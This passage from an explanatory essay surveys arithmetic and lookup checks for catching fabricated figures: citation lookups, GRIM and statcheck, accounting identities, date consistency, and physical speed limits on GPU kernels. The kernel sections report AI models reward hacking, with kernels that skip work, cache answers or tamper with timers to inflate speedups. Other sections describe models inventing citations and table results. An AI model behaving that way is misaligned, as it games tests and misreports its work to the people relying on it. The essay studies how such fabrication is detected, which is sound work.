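| Is it the book that the citation names? | The catalogue entry and the citation |
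| Does the book support the claim? | The book itself |

The first two are impossibility checks, as long as they are applied to the number and not the book. The third is borderline, like the stored list of country codes, because it rejects genuine numbers once the list is out of date. The last three are lookups, and even those can mislead. The ISBN 0-590-76484-5 passes the check, but the publisher Scholastic gave it to two books, a novel based on a video game and a collection called *Wacky Laws*.

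Nearly all the useful tests for a DOI are lookups, and their results depend on how much the program looks up. Of GPT-4o's 33 fabricated citations with a DOI, testing whether the link works would have caught only the 12 whose DOIs were invalid. Comparing each citation with the paper its DOI leads to would have caught all 33. But the DOI was also wrong on 51 of the 135 genuine citations that had one, so this comparison would have flagged 84 citations, only 39% of them fabricated. The other 84 citations, whose DOIs did match, were all genuine. Passing this comparison is therefore much stronger evidence than passing a check-digit test, because it shows that the cited paper exists.

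Linardon and colleagues had to do much more than follow a link to establish that a citation was fabricated. They searched Google Scholar for the reference, then for the authors and the title separately, and repeated this in several other databases. If they found nothing, they went through the relevant issue of the journal and searched the publisher's website.

A paper or book that exists may still have nothing to do with the claim it is cited for. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林承志, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Wikipedia's clean-up volunteers, describes an AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited real but off-topic German and French sources. The French one was about a different species. One volunteer has built an AI tool to find citations that do not support the text, but Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the clean-up project, says the tool also makes mistakes.

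## Arithmetic and the limits on reported numbers

Survey results and sales figures have no check digits, but arithmetic still limits what they can be. For example, a total has to match its parts, and an average has to be possible for the stated number of people. The more tightly other numbers constrain a figure, the less likely an invented figure is to fit them by chance.

### Ranges

The simplest rules set a lowest and a highest value, as the invoice schema did for the VAT rate. The average answer on a scale from 1 to 7, for example, must lie between 1 and 7. Hardware also sets limits, such as the shortest time a chip needs for a computation. A less obvious limit applies to the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their mean. It reaches its maximum when half the people choose each end of the scale. For 28 people on a scale from 1 to 7, that maximum is 3.06,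 so a reported 3.40 is impossible.

Range rules rarely catch an invented number, because a model with access to the scale will usually generate a value within it. On a scale from 1 to 7, a range rule accepts all 601 possible two-decimal values as a mean. The rule also has to suit the type of number, since a 100% limit applies to a share of customers but not to sales growth, which can reach 150%.

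### Totals

A sum rule works only when the parts don't overlap and leave nothing out. If respondents may tick several boxes, the shares can add up to far more than 100%, and a list of a firm's five largest costs will normally fall short of its total costs. Rounding causes smaller discrepancies. Ten shares that total 100% can add up to anywhere from 96% to 105% after each is rounded to a whole percentage, so a program that checks long lists has to accept small discrepancies, which also lets small errors through.

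The catch rate depends on how the model arrived at the total. If it wrote down a plausible figure without adding up the parts, the total will usually be wrong, but if it added them up, the total will be right even if it invented every part.

*Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) uses sum rules to filter what language models extract from receipts and invoices. The program tests, for example, whether the items add up to the subtotal and whether net plus tax equals the gross amount. It accepts a difference of up to 0.5% to allow for rounding, so a €1,250 invoice can be about €6 out and still pass. It also skips any equation with a missing value, so a model can avoid a test by leaving a field empty.

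The false alarms are easier to judge than the catch rate, because an annotator corrected the labels of two public collections of receipts by hand. Even so, 3.5% of the documents in one collection and 4.5% in the other failed at least one rule. The most common cause was the program confusing decimal commas with thousands separators, followed by discounts that the receipt gave only as a percentage and figures that were cropped or faded. A few receipts had the wrong sum printed on them, so the check would reject an accurate copy but pass one in which the model had corrected the total.

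### Accounting identities

Company accounts contain many more of these relationships. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the cash at the end of the cash flow statement must equal the cash on the balance sheet. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, measured how many errors such rules catch. He took the annual accounts of 43 large US companies and made 1,942 altered copies, each with one figure changed by a set percentage. A program with 15 rules caught 52.8% of the altered copies and flagged none of the originals. The catch rate varied enormously with the kind of error:

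| Planted error | Copies | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between two statements | 738 | 100% |
| One figure changed, in tests of error size | 172 | 32.0% |
| Wrong sum within a statement | 516 | 31.0% |
| Mismatch with the previous year | 516 | 14.2% |

The size of an error hardly affected whether the program caught it. The program caught even a 0.5% change to a figure that a rule covered, but missed a 20% change to one that no rule covered. Size began to matter only when Panda made the rules more tolerant. The catch rate fell to 38.6% with a tolerance of 1%, and to 21.5% with a tolerance of 5%.

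The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of the program's reliability, because Panda had chosen rules that held exactly in the original accounts and had calculated some missing figures from the others. When he extended the program to 30 rules, it caught every altered copy but also flagged all 43 originals. One of the extra rules required capital expenditure to equal all the cash used for investing. Companies also spend cash on buying other firms and securities, so some real accounts missed this rule by more than 1,000%.

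Language models made the same mistake when Panda asked them to check the accounts. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, flagged 41 of the 43 originals. In Cisco's accounts, it added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged the total because it didn't match the reported current assets of $35.0 billion. The sum was right, but the simplified statement left out other current assets. Panda's checklist may have encouraged this mistake, since it listed some of the sums as if they were complete. Claude Sonnet 4, also a 2025 model, used the same checklist and flagged none of the originals. It caught all 62 altered copies in the sample, but stray decimals had made some of the planted figures easier to detect. After Panda rounded the planted figures, it caught only 79%.

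These are single errors in otherwise genuine accounts, so the catch rates may not carry over to accounts that a model invents entirely. Such accounts could violate many identities at once, or none if the model calculates the totals.

Sum rules are usually one signal among several. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Singaporean bank OCBC that estimates whether a model has read each field of an invoice or order form correctly. It combines 34 measurements, including how far the net amount plus tax is from the gross amount. The position of the value on the page and the legibility of the print accounted for 88% of the measurements' influence on the estimate. Content rules and agreement with a second model made up the other 12%, with agreement the most influential of these. Many of the fields are names or dates with nothing to add up,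 so the sum rule could still be decisive for the few amounts it covers.

There is less evidence from medicine. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) ran six kinds of consistency check on 3,786 statements. Removing the checks on numbers and negations lowered the fact-checker's precision by more than 8%, while the check on timing mattered less.

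### Means that no group could produce

A range rule accepts all 601 two-decimal values from 1 to 7 as the mean of a group's whole-number ratings. Most of them are impossible if the group is small, because the mean is the sum of the ratings, a whole number, divided by the number of ratings, *n*. In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) turned this into a check on published research. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

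Suppose a report gives 3.47 as the mean answer of 28 people who each chose a whole number. The sum of their answers must also be a whole number. Multiplying 3.47 by 28 gives 97.16, which is between 97 and 98. But 97/28 rounds to 3.46 and 98/28 is 3.50, and any other sum gives a mean further from 3.47, so no set of answers from 28 people can produce the reported mean.

The test also works as a formula. A mean *M* reported to two decimals could be any value from *M* − 0.005 up to, but not including, *M* + 0.005. The sum must then lie between *n*(*M* − 0.005) and *n*(*M* + 0.005), so the mean is possible only if that interval contains a whole number. For a mean of 3.47 and 28 people, the interval runs from 97.02 to 97.30 and contains no whole number.

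If a model generates the last two digits of a two-decimal mean at random, the mean passes with probability *n*/100 for any group size *n* below 100, apart from a few sizes where an exact half can round either way. With 28 people, for example, dividing the whole-number sum by 28 leaves a remainder from 0 to 27, so the exact mean can have only 28 different fractional parts. These are 1/28, or about 0.036, apart. Because that gap is more than 0.01, no two of them round to the same ending, so exactly 28 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 are possible.

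| People in the group | Chance that one invented mean passes | Chance that six all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 28 | 28% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 75 | 75% | 17.8% |
| 100 or more | 100% | 100% |

For a single mean from 10 people, GRIM is as strict as the check digit of a 13-digit ISBN. With 100 or more people it rules nothing out, because every two-decimal mean is possible. Means made up by a model may also pass GRIM more often than random numbers would. An ending of .50 is possible for every even number of people, so a model that favours round figures will fail less often.

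A third decimal extends the test to groups of up to 1,000. The same limit applies to percentages with one decimal, because they are equivalent to fractions with three. In the made-up survey at the start, 48 people could produce only 49 of the 1,001 possible percentages from 0.0% to 100.0%, so an invented percentage would have about a 5% chance of passing.

The same reasoning applies to the test scores that AI agents report for other models. On a test with 500 questions, each question is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a score of 71.3% is impossible for a single run, though it is possible for an average of several runs.

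*The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extends GRIM to standard deviations, using the fact that the squares of whole numbers also add up to a whole number. If 28 people give whole-number answers with a mean of exactly 3.50, their answers add up to 98. A standard deviation of 1.21 would then require the squares of those answers to add up to between 382.2 and 382.9, which is impossible because that range contains no whole number.

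### What GRIM found in human papers

Brown and Heathers searched 260 psychology articles, nearly all from 2011 to 2015, and found 71 with means they could test. Of these articles, 36 (51%) had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles. Eight authors shared their data, and a ninth checked the figures personally. Eight of these nine articles had errors of the kind GRIM detects.

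Most of the causes were ordinary mistakes. One team had dropped several participants from the analysis but still counted them in the sample. Another team's spreadsheet formula covered the wrong cells, so it included one group's mean as a person's answer when calculating the next group's mean. Others had overlooked missing answers or copied a number wrongly. The remaining twelve articles may be different, since people with invented data have good reason not to share it.

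Other numbers in a paper can sometimes help distinguish a typing error from fabrication. Brown and Heathers give the example of two groups of 44 people with means of 5.36 and 4.77. Comparing the groups gives a *t* value (the difference between two means relative to the variation in the data) of 2.31. If somebody mistypes 5.36 as 5.63, the reported mean is impossible for 44 people, but the reported *t* value of 2.31 still matches the correct mean. If the paper instead reported a *t* value of 3.36, which matches the impossible mean, a typing error would be much less likely. The author may have made up the means and put them into an online calculator.

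### When a sound mean fails

GRIM assumes that every person gave one whole number and that the checker knows how many people there were. Both assumptions are often false. Suppose 21 people each answer three questions and a report gives the average of all the answers as 3.78. No whole number divided by 21 rounds to 3.78, but there were 63 answers, and 238/63 does. The right divisor is the number of people times the number of questions, but this larger divisor weakens the test. An invented mean passes 63% of the time in this example, and always passes with 25 people and five questions.

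*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over the correct divisor. A critic applied GRIM to experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal and flagged several means as impossible. The experimenters replied that each score was an average of two or three ratings. With the divisor corrected to account for this, some of the flagged means were possible.

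Ages cause similar trouble, because some researchers record them in completed years and others calculate them from dates of birth. Missing answers change the divisor, and the table doesn't show it. Dropping a trailing zero changes the apparent precision. For 16 whole-number answers, a mean of 3.4 is possible if the author rounded to one decimal place, but impossible if the author shortened it from 3.40.

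Whether a reported mean passes the check can depend on the rounding rule. In a trial with 40 cancer patients in each group, one reported mean was 5.67. A sum of 227 gives exactly 5.675, which most people would round to 5.68. The 2026 commentary counts this as a borderline failure, but Brown and Heathers would have passed it because they allow an exact half to be rounded either way. The journal later retracted the trial report after concerns about its data and *p*-values. That makes the strict rule look better in this case, but it would also flag honest authors whose software rounds differently.

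A program that applies GRIM to a model's report must first work out which group each mean describes and how many answers it averages. Errors in this step would probably cause most false alarms. Even reading carefully by hand, Brown and Heathers mistook one multi-question score for a single answer. The test is much safer if the user's request or the agent's own files specify the sample size.

### Recomputing the statistics

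Some papers print enough numbers for a program to redo part of the analysis. Psychologists usually report a test in a fixed format, such as "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05". The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its *p*-value is below .05. Since the *t* value and the degrees of freedom determine the *p*-value, a program can recalculate it and compare it with the reported one.

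Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, checked reported *p*-values with a program called statcheck. It converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the standard format, recalculates each *p*-value and marks those that do not match. Statcheck marks a mismatch as a gross inconsistency if it changes whether the result is significant.

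The program allows for rounding. In the example above, a *t* value of exactly 2.0 gives a *p*-value of .055, which contradicts "*p* < .05". But a reported 2.0 could be rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, and the *p*-value at 2.05 is .0498, so the result passes. A reported 2.00 would have failed. As with GRIM, extra decimals make a report easier to check.

Statcheck found 258,105 results in 16,695 articles. About half of the articles had at least one inconsistent *p*-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. Errors were much rarer among individual results. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* puts the rates at 9.7% of *p*-values for any inconsistency and 1.4% for gross ones. The articles appeared before language models could write them, so these rates show how often people report numbers that cannot all be right.

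Some of the mismatches are false alarms. Researchers who run many tests often raise their *p*-values to compensate, and statcheck does not account for this. It also treats a test as checking for differences in both directions unless the article uses a phrase such as "one-tailed" and the result is consistent with a one-tailed test. *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models* adds that the program can misread chi-square results because publishers print the symbol in many ways. Statcheck also flags "*p* = .000", since a *p*-value cannot be exactly zero, but most authors who write it have only copied a rounded figure from their software.

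Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with an earlier hand check of 49 articles. The hand-checkers had extracted 1,148 results and statcheck 775. According to *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, only 712 were on both lists, so statcheck missed 38% of the results that people had found. Most of the missed results were in tables or had an extra number in the middle. Statcheck can therefore miss an invented result just because the model formatted it unusually.

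When statcheck does read a result, it is fairly accurate. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies in which statcheck caught more than 83% of inconsistent results and passed more than 96% of consistent ones. But the typical article with readable results had 11 of them. At a 4% false-alarm rate, an article with 11 consistent results would have a 36% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent.

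GRIM and statcheck catch different mistakes. Brown and Heathers open their paper with a made-up study in which 28 students drink Kool-Aid and 27 drink water before rating whether pigs can fly. The *p*-value agrees with the *t* value, which agrees with the means and standard deviations, so recomputing the statistics finds no error. But the means, 5.19 and 3.87, are both impossible for groups of those sizes. Someone who invents the individual answers and then calculates everything correctly passes both checks, which is why Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, consider fabricated clinical data a blind spot for such tools. A genuine mean that an agent copied from the wrong experiment can also pass GRIM, particularly if the groups are the same size.

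### Numbers that models make up

The best evidence on machine-made tables comes from *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026). Its dataset contains 1,173 generated papers and 1,215 human-written ones, all on language technology and all with tables of experimental results. GPT-4o wrote most of the generated papers after being given the abstracts of related real ones. It ran no experiments, so it made up the results in its tables. Three doctoral students tried to tell 25 generated tables from 25 real ones and did only moderately better than chance.

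The generated tables had weaker arithmetic coherence than human tables. Their numbers were less often the difference or percentage change between others in the same row, such as the improvement over an earlier method. They also repeated values more often, used fewer decimals and had columns that rose or fell more smoothly. Checks for these features detect implausible data rather than impossible data, like the check for hogs whose weight barely changes from week to week. A real table may have no column for improvements, and real results sometimes rise smoothly.

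Huang and colleagues combined such features in a classifier, a program that learns from examples to score how likely a paper is to be generated. They also included the shape of the tables and a measure of how improbable the digits are under a language model, compared with the headings. They report its performance as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated paper scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The classifier reached 0.987 on papers by GPT-4o and 0.883 on papers by GPT-5.2, a newer model whose papers were not in its training data.

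Much of the success on GPT-4o's papers may have little to do with the numbers. A simpler classifier that used only the shape of the tables, such as the number of rows and columns, reached 0.963. The comparison of digits with headings, which the researchers present as their key feature, reached only 0.64 to 0.79 on its own, depending on which language model did the scoring. GPT-4o wrote its papers from a fixed template, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize that template's tables.

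The drop from 0.987 to 0.883 also understates how much worse the classifier would be in use. Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of human papers would fail. The classifier then caught 93.3% of GPT-4o's papers but only 21.8% of GPT-5.2's, with an actual false-alarm rate of 5.4% in both cases. If GPT-4o had generated 10% of the papers in a pile, 66% of the flagged papers would be generated. With GPT-5.2, only 31% would be, and a pass would lower the probability that a paper was generated only from 10% to 8.4%. The researchers recommend using the classifier to choose which papers a person should look at, not as proof of fabrication.

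They compared it with two detectors of machine-written text, not with GRIM or statcheck, so the study gives no catch rate for impossibility checks on generated tables. Such a rate would need a human baseline, because published AI papers contain many errors too. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 search 2,500 of these papers for objective mistakes. It reported an average of 4.7 per paper, about 9% of them in tables or figures. Human reviewers confirmed 83% of the 316 reported mistakes they checked. In a separate test, GPT-5 found only 60% of the errors that the researchers had planted, so the real number of mistakes may well be higher.

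## Physical limits on claimed performance

A reported running time can also be impossible, because a chip needs a minimum amount of time for any given computation. This limit is useful for checking AI-written kernels, which are programs for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Developers judge kernels mainly by speed, which creates an obvious incentive to report impossibly short times.

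In a typical task, the model is given a short program written with PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI systems, and must write a kernel that produces the same answer faster. A test program compares the two answers on sample inputs, times both versions and divides PyTorch's time by the kernel's to get the speedup. If PyTorch takes 6 milliseconds (ms) and the kernel takes 2 ms, the speedup is 3.

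Models sometimes get a high speedup by reward hacking, which means exploiting a test to score well instead of doing the intended task. For example, a kernel may skip part of the calculation without the sample inputs revealing it, or do its work while the clock is not running. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a project that trained a model to write kernels, a timing loophole made 82 of 250 kernels appear faster than they were, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. The clock did show those times, but the kernels had not done the whole computation in them. A physical limit can expose such a claim just as well as one based on a time that a model made up.

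### The speed-of-light bound

A GPU has to move data between its memory and its processors, and it has to do arithmetic. Both have a maximum rate, and MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* explains that one or the other sets a ceiling on a kernel's performance. The speed-of-light bound is the shortest running time that the two rates allow:

shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak computing rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

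An operation is one addition or multiplication, and bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver or accept per second. The formula takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a GPU can fetch the next batch of data while it works on the current one. The formula also assumes that the kernel reads every input from memory once, writes every result once and never waits.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices (tables of numbers) on an H100, an Nvidia GPU. Each entry in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the full multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. Each number occupies 4 bytes, so reading two matrices and writing a third moves about 201 million bytes.

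At the fixed clock speed used in the tests, the H100 can do about 375 trillion of these operations per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic takes at least 0.367 ms and the data transfer at least 0.060 ms, so the lower bound on the total time is 0.367 ms.

### Testing a claimed time

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) built *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark based on this bound. It has 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models and runs on the B200, a newer Nvidia GPU. A tool called SOLAR traces each PyTorch program, counts its operations and bytes, and calculates the bound.

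One of the problems multiplies two matrices and adds a third to the result. This requires moving about 126 million bytes and doing about 54 billion operations, or 427 per byte. The B200 can move 8 trillion bytes per second, so the data transfer needs only 0.016 ms. The arithmetic takes longer, so the minimum runtime is 0.06 ms.

Suppose, for illustration, that the PyTorch version takes 0.24 ms. A kernel that does all of the arithmetic can then have a speedup of at most 4:

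| Claimed speedup | Claimed time | Enough time for the arithmetic? | Enough time to move the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 ms | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.06 ms | Just enough | Yes |
| 6 | 0.04 ms | No | Yes |
| 24 | 0.01 ms | No | No |

The claims of 6 and 24 fail. The claim of 2 passes, even if the model never ran the kernel.

The checker needs the kernel's running time, because a speedup alone shows very little. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports false speedups of more than 1,000x from a kernel that stored its answer from the first run and returned it in later ones. But another kernel in the paper had a legitimate average speedup of 1,101x. It picks the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens in a text. If a text has no more than 2,048 tokens, the kernel can pick them all without scoring any, whereas the PyTorch version still calculates every score.

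A claimed speedup can sometimes be ruled out by calculating how slow the original program would have to have been. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel by GPT-5.5 with a reported speedup of 374. The task was to replace every negative number in a 4,096 × 393,216 matrix with zero. Reading and writing that matrix moves about 12.9 billion bytes, which takes at least 2.7 ms on the H200 GPU used in the paper. If the speedup were real, PyTorch would have taken at least a second to do a job that should take a few milliseconds.

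The sample inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel had returned the matrix unchanged. Zhang and colleagues caught this by reversing the signs of the inputs, and did not need the bound.

Speedups can also mislead even when every running time is physically possible. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88 under stricter testing, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from letting PyTorch use a faster number format that the earlier comparison had not enabled.

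### How often kernels break the bound

Hari and colleagues tested the bound as a check on 59 problems from KernelBench, a widely used collection of 250 kernel-writing tasks. They used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, all now older models, in several configurations, with 40 attempts at each problem. They flagged any kernel that ran in less than 90% of the minimum time, a margin that allowed for timing errors. A model judge also reviewed the code, and another program flagged attempts that only called existing library functions.

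Few kernels broke the bound, because most of those that skipped work were still slower than the physical limit. Kernels running exactly at the bound would have had an average speedup of 7.46 over PyTorch. The best configuration of GPT-5.2 averaged 2.85 after all the checks, so its accepted kernels typically took about 2.6 times the minimum time. A kernel that slow could skip half its work without breaking the bound.

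Without the checks, that configuration's average would have been 5.34 instead of 2.85. Even the inflated average is below the physical limit of 7.46, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem.

The three checks together removed between 7 and 314 attempts per configuration. These included correct solutions made up entirely of library calls, so the numbers are not counts of fabrication. Hari and colleagues excluded such solutions because they wanted to measure how well the models write new kernels. For one configuration of GPT-5-mini, including them would have raised the average speedup from 1.27 to 2.28.

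The model judge received the code along with the calculation behind the bound, which describes how much arithmetic and data transfer a kernel should need if it does the full computation. This may help a judge notice a missing step even when the running time is physically possible.

In SOL-ExecBench, checks during the run and a model judge together flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common problem was using less precise numbers than the task required, which 259 kernels did. Another 134 tampered with the functions that measure time. Because the 14.5% reflects several defences combined, it is weak evidence of how many false claims the bound would catch by itself.

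### Why a violation calls for an audit

Lin and colleagues treat a kernel runtime below the bound as an "audit signal" that prompts a review of both the kernel and the bound. The bound depends on assumptions about the number format, the chip and the method of calculation, and a legitimate kernel can violate any of them.

The minimum possible time depends on the number format because a GPU computes faster with shorter numbers. In the matrix multiplication on the H100, switching to a 16-bit format doubles the computing rate and lowers the minimum from 0.367 ms to 0.183 ms. A claimed time of 0.25 ms is therefore impossible in the original format but possible in the 16-bit one.

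Whether switching to 16-bit numbers is cheating depends on the rules. Hari and colleagues allowed it, so they checked against the 16-bit bound. SOL-ExecBench allows it only in some cases, and only if the answer stays accurate enough. A kernel that used 8-bit numbers could beat even the 16-bit bound, though its answers might be too inaccurate to pass.

The checker also needs the right figures for the chip. For the same multiplication in a 16-bit format, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives a lower bound of 0.138 ms, while Hari and colleagues calculated 0.183 ms. The lab may have assumed the H100's full clock speed, which would explain the difference, since Hari and colleagues fixed theirs at about three quarters of the maximum. A legitimate kernel that took 0.15 ms at full speed would fail Hari and colleagues' check.

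Using too high a peak rate lets false claims through. Nvidia publishes one peak rate for ordinary matrices and another, twice as high, for matrices in which a fixed share of the entries are zero. A checker who used the higher rate for an ordinary matrix would calculate half the correct minimum time for the arithmetic.

Data left over from an earlier run can also cause a false alarm. If the inputs are still in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, the kernel need not fetch them again and may beat the limit on data transfer. SOL-ExecBench avoids this by clearing that memory before each timed run.

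The hardest cases are mathematically valid shortcuts. Problem 80 in KernelBench multiplies two matrices, takes the largest value in each row, subtracts the row's average and applies a function that turns zero into zero. By the time the average is subtracted, each row contains only one number, which is its own average, so the subtraction always gives zero and the whole program does too.

Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench problems whose answer is always zero, on which a model can report speedups of 30 to 200 times. A kernel that writes zeros without multiplying anything is correct for every input to these problems, so Zhang and colleagues' extra test inputs could not catch the shortcut. Such a kernel would still break a bound that counts the multiplication. They removed the three problems from their benchmark, and Hari and colleagues also left out Problem 80.

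The operation count comes from the steps in the PyTorch program, but another method may get the right answer with less work. For example, a matrix multiplication method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 splits each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. For large matrices, this removes about an eighth of the arithmetic, which in principle is enough to fall outside a 10% margin.

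Lin and colleagues point out that SOLAR also considers only the sizes of the inputs, not their values. It can therefore miss legitimate savings when the data repeat or follow a simple pattern. A violation shows that the kernel did not do the assumed operations in the assumed format on the assumed chip. Someone has to look at the code to tell whether the result came from cheating or from a better method.

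### How close honest kernels come to the bound

The bound catches only claimed times faster than physics allows, so any false claim between the best time actually achieved and the bound will pass. There is little room for such claims when real kernels run close to the bound, but if they take ten times as long, a model can exaggerate its speedup almost tenfold.

SOL-ExecBench measures the distance with a score:

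score = (old time − bound) / [(new time − bound) + (old time − bound)]

A kernel that matches the old program's speed scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. If the bound is 0.06 ms and the old program takes 0.24 ms, a kernel that takes 0.12 ms scores 0.75. A claimed time of 0.04 ms would score 1.125, and any score above 1 means the time is below the bound.

The kernels that Lin and colleagues' own agents wrote had a median score of 0.732 against PyTorch, which means they typically closed about 63% of the gap to the bound. The fastest of them became the new baseline. Progress against that baseline can be slow. On one problem in *KernelArc* (2026), a single agent stalled at 0.441 and a team of agents reached 0.546, which closes only about 17% of the gap between the new baseline and the bound.

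Other studies allow a comparison of running times with the bound. *SOLAR* (2026) compares ordinary PyTorch programs with it. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports that a perfect kernel would be about 29 times as fast as the standard on SOL-ExecBench's 26 problems from FlashInfer-Bench, a collection based on systems that run language models. *ForgeKernel* (2026), an automated kernel-writing system, averaged 5.54 times the standard on those problems in October 2026. The problems, chips and number formats differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable:

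| Programs | Average running time |
|---|---|
| Best accepted kernel for each of Hari and colleagues' 59 problems | 1.9 times the bound |
| PyTorch on single operations | 4.3 times the bound |
| ForgeKernel on 26 problems from language models | About 5 times the bound |
| PyTorch on short chains of operations | 21.6 times the bound |
| PyTorch on complete AI models | 54.6 times the bound |

The check would therefore rule out a made-up 20x speedup over PyTorch for a typical single operation, but the same claim would easily pass for a typical complete model. The check is weakest for programs with many steps, where a missing step is also easiest to overlook.

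Small jobs also leave a lot of room for false claims, because they cannot keep the whole chip busy. In one of Luo and colleagues' kernels, the final stage used 1.8% of the GPU's computing capacity and 0.8% of its memory bandwidth. It spent most of its time starting up and waiting, which the bound doesn't include. A model could have claimed a far shorter time for that stage without breaking the bound.

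A more realistic bound would catch more false claims. The simple formula assumes that the chip can hold all the data it reuses, but a large matrix may not fit, so the kernel has to fetch parts of it again. SOLAR can account for the size of on-chip memory, which raises the minimum time for such jobs. Adding a typical start-up delay would raise it further, but that delay is not a physical limit, and an unusually good kernel might beat it.

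The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab goes further and recommends looking closely at any kernel that approaches the simple bound, since real kernels rarely do. This is an implausibility check, because a very good kernel could legitimately come that close. As models write faster kernels, the check will raise more false alarms, but there will be less room to overstate a kernel's speed without exceeding the bound.

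## Dates and the order of events

A report may give a date that does not exist, or several dates that are each plausible but cannot all be right. The arithmetic is simple, but it can be hard to tell what a date refers to.

### Four kinds of impossible date

| Kind | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The date does not exist | 31 April 2026 | The calendar |
| Events are in an impossible order | A patient leaves hospital before arriving | A rule about which event comes first |
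| Durations do not fit | An 84-day trial between 1 March and 15 May | Arithmetic |
| Something did not exist yet | A text message in Victorian London | A list of when things began |

A date is easier to test if it comes with a weekday, because a weekday picked at random matches the date only one time in seven. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) shows a patient's record before and after software replaced the names and dates to protect privacy. The new version says the patient was born on Tuesday, 18 June 1980, but that day was a Wednesday. At a visit in September 2023, the patient, now 43, mentions a 50th birthday "last June". The record also puts the patient in their early 50s three years before the visit, which is impossible for someone who has just turned 50, whatever their date of birth.

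Checking that dates are in the right order catches fewer fabrications, because two random dates are in the right order half the time, and a model that has just written a start date will probably write a later end date.

Catching anachronisms takes some knowledge of history. In one of the machine-written stories that Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected for *Lost in Stories*, a lady in Victorian London takes out her iPhone and posts on Instagram. *PaperDoctor* (2026), a system that reviews draft papers, found a reference that dated the announcement of the model GPT-4.5 to 2024, although OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025. The system looked this up on the web, but a program could use a stored list of release dates instead. Past release dates don't change, unlike country codes, so an old list won't reject good references, although it will miss errors about new products. In this case,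 failing the check proves only that the year is wrong, since GPT-4.5 is real.

### Finding a contradiction among several dates

Order and duration both concern the difference between two times, so one method can test them together. Suppose a report says that a trial started no earlier than 1 March, lasted at least 84 days and ended by 15 May. Each statement is unremarkable. Let *O* be 1 March, *S* the start of the trial and *E* its end, all counted in days. 15 May is 75 days after 1 March, so the statements become:

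| Statement | Limit | Arrow | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended by 15 May | *E* − *O* ≤ 75 | *O* → *E* | 75 |
| Lasted at least 84 days | *S* − *E* ≤ −84 | *E* → *S* | −84 |
| Started no earlier than 1 March | *O* − *S* ≤ 0 | *S* → *O* | 0 |

The second and third statements set minimums, and reversing the subtraction turns them into maximums. The arrows follow the convention in *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019), where an arrow from *A* to *B* with weight *w* means *B* comes at most *w* days after *A*.

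The three arrows form a cycle, from *O* to *E* to *S* and back to *O*. Their weights add up to 75 − 84 + 0 = −9. The left-hand sides of the limits add up to zero, because each time appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Together, the three statements imply that 0 ≤ −9, so no set of dates can satisfy them. Even a trial that started on 1 March would have run until 24 May, nine days too late.

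If no cycle has a negative total, the statements are compatible. *Models and algorithms for simple disjunctive temporal problems* (2023) explains that the lengths of the shortest paths through the graph then give a set of dates that fits them all. If the deadline were 31 May, for example, the total would be +7, and the trial could have started on any day from 1 to 8 March.

A program can find a negative cycle with the Bellman–Ford algorithm:

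1. Give every time a trial value of 0.
2. Go through the arrows. If the value at the head of an arrow is greater than the value at its tail plus the weight, lower it to that sum.
3. Repeat. With *n* times, the values settle within *n* − 1 rounds if the statements are compatible.

The trial involves three times, so the values should settle within two rounds. Instead, all three values fall by nine days in every round from the second onwards.

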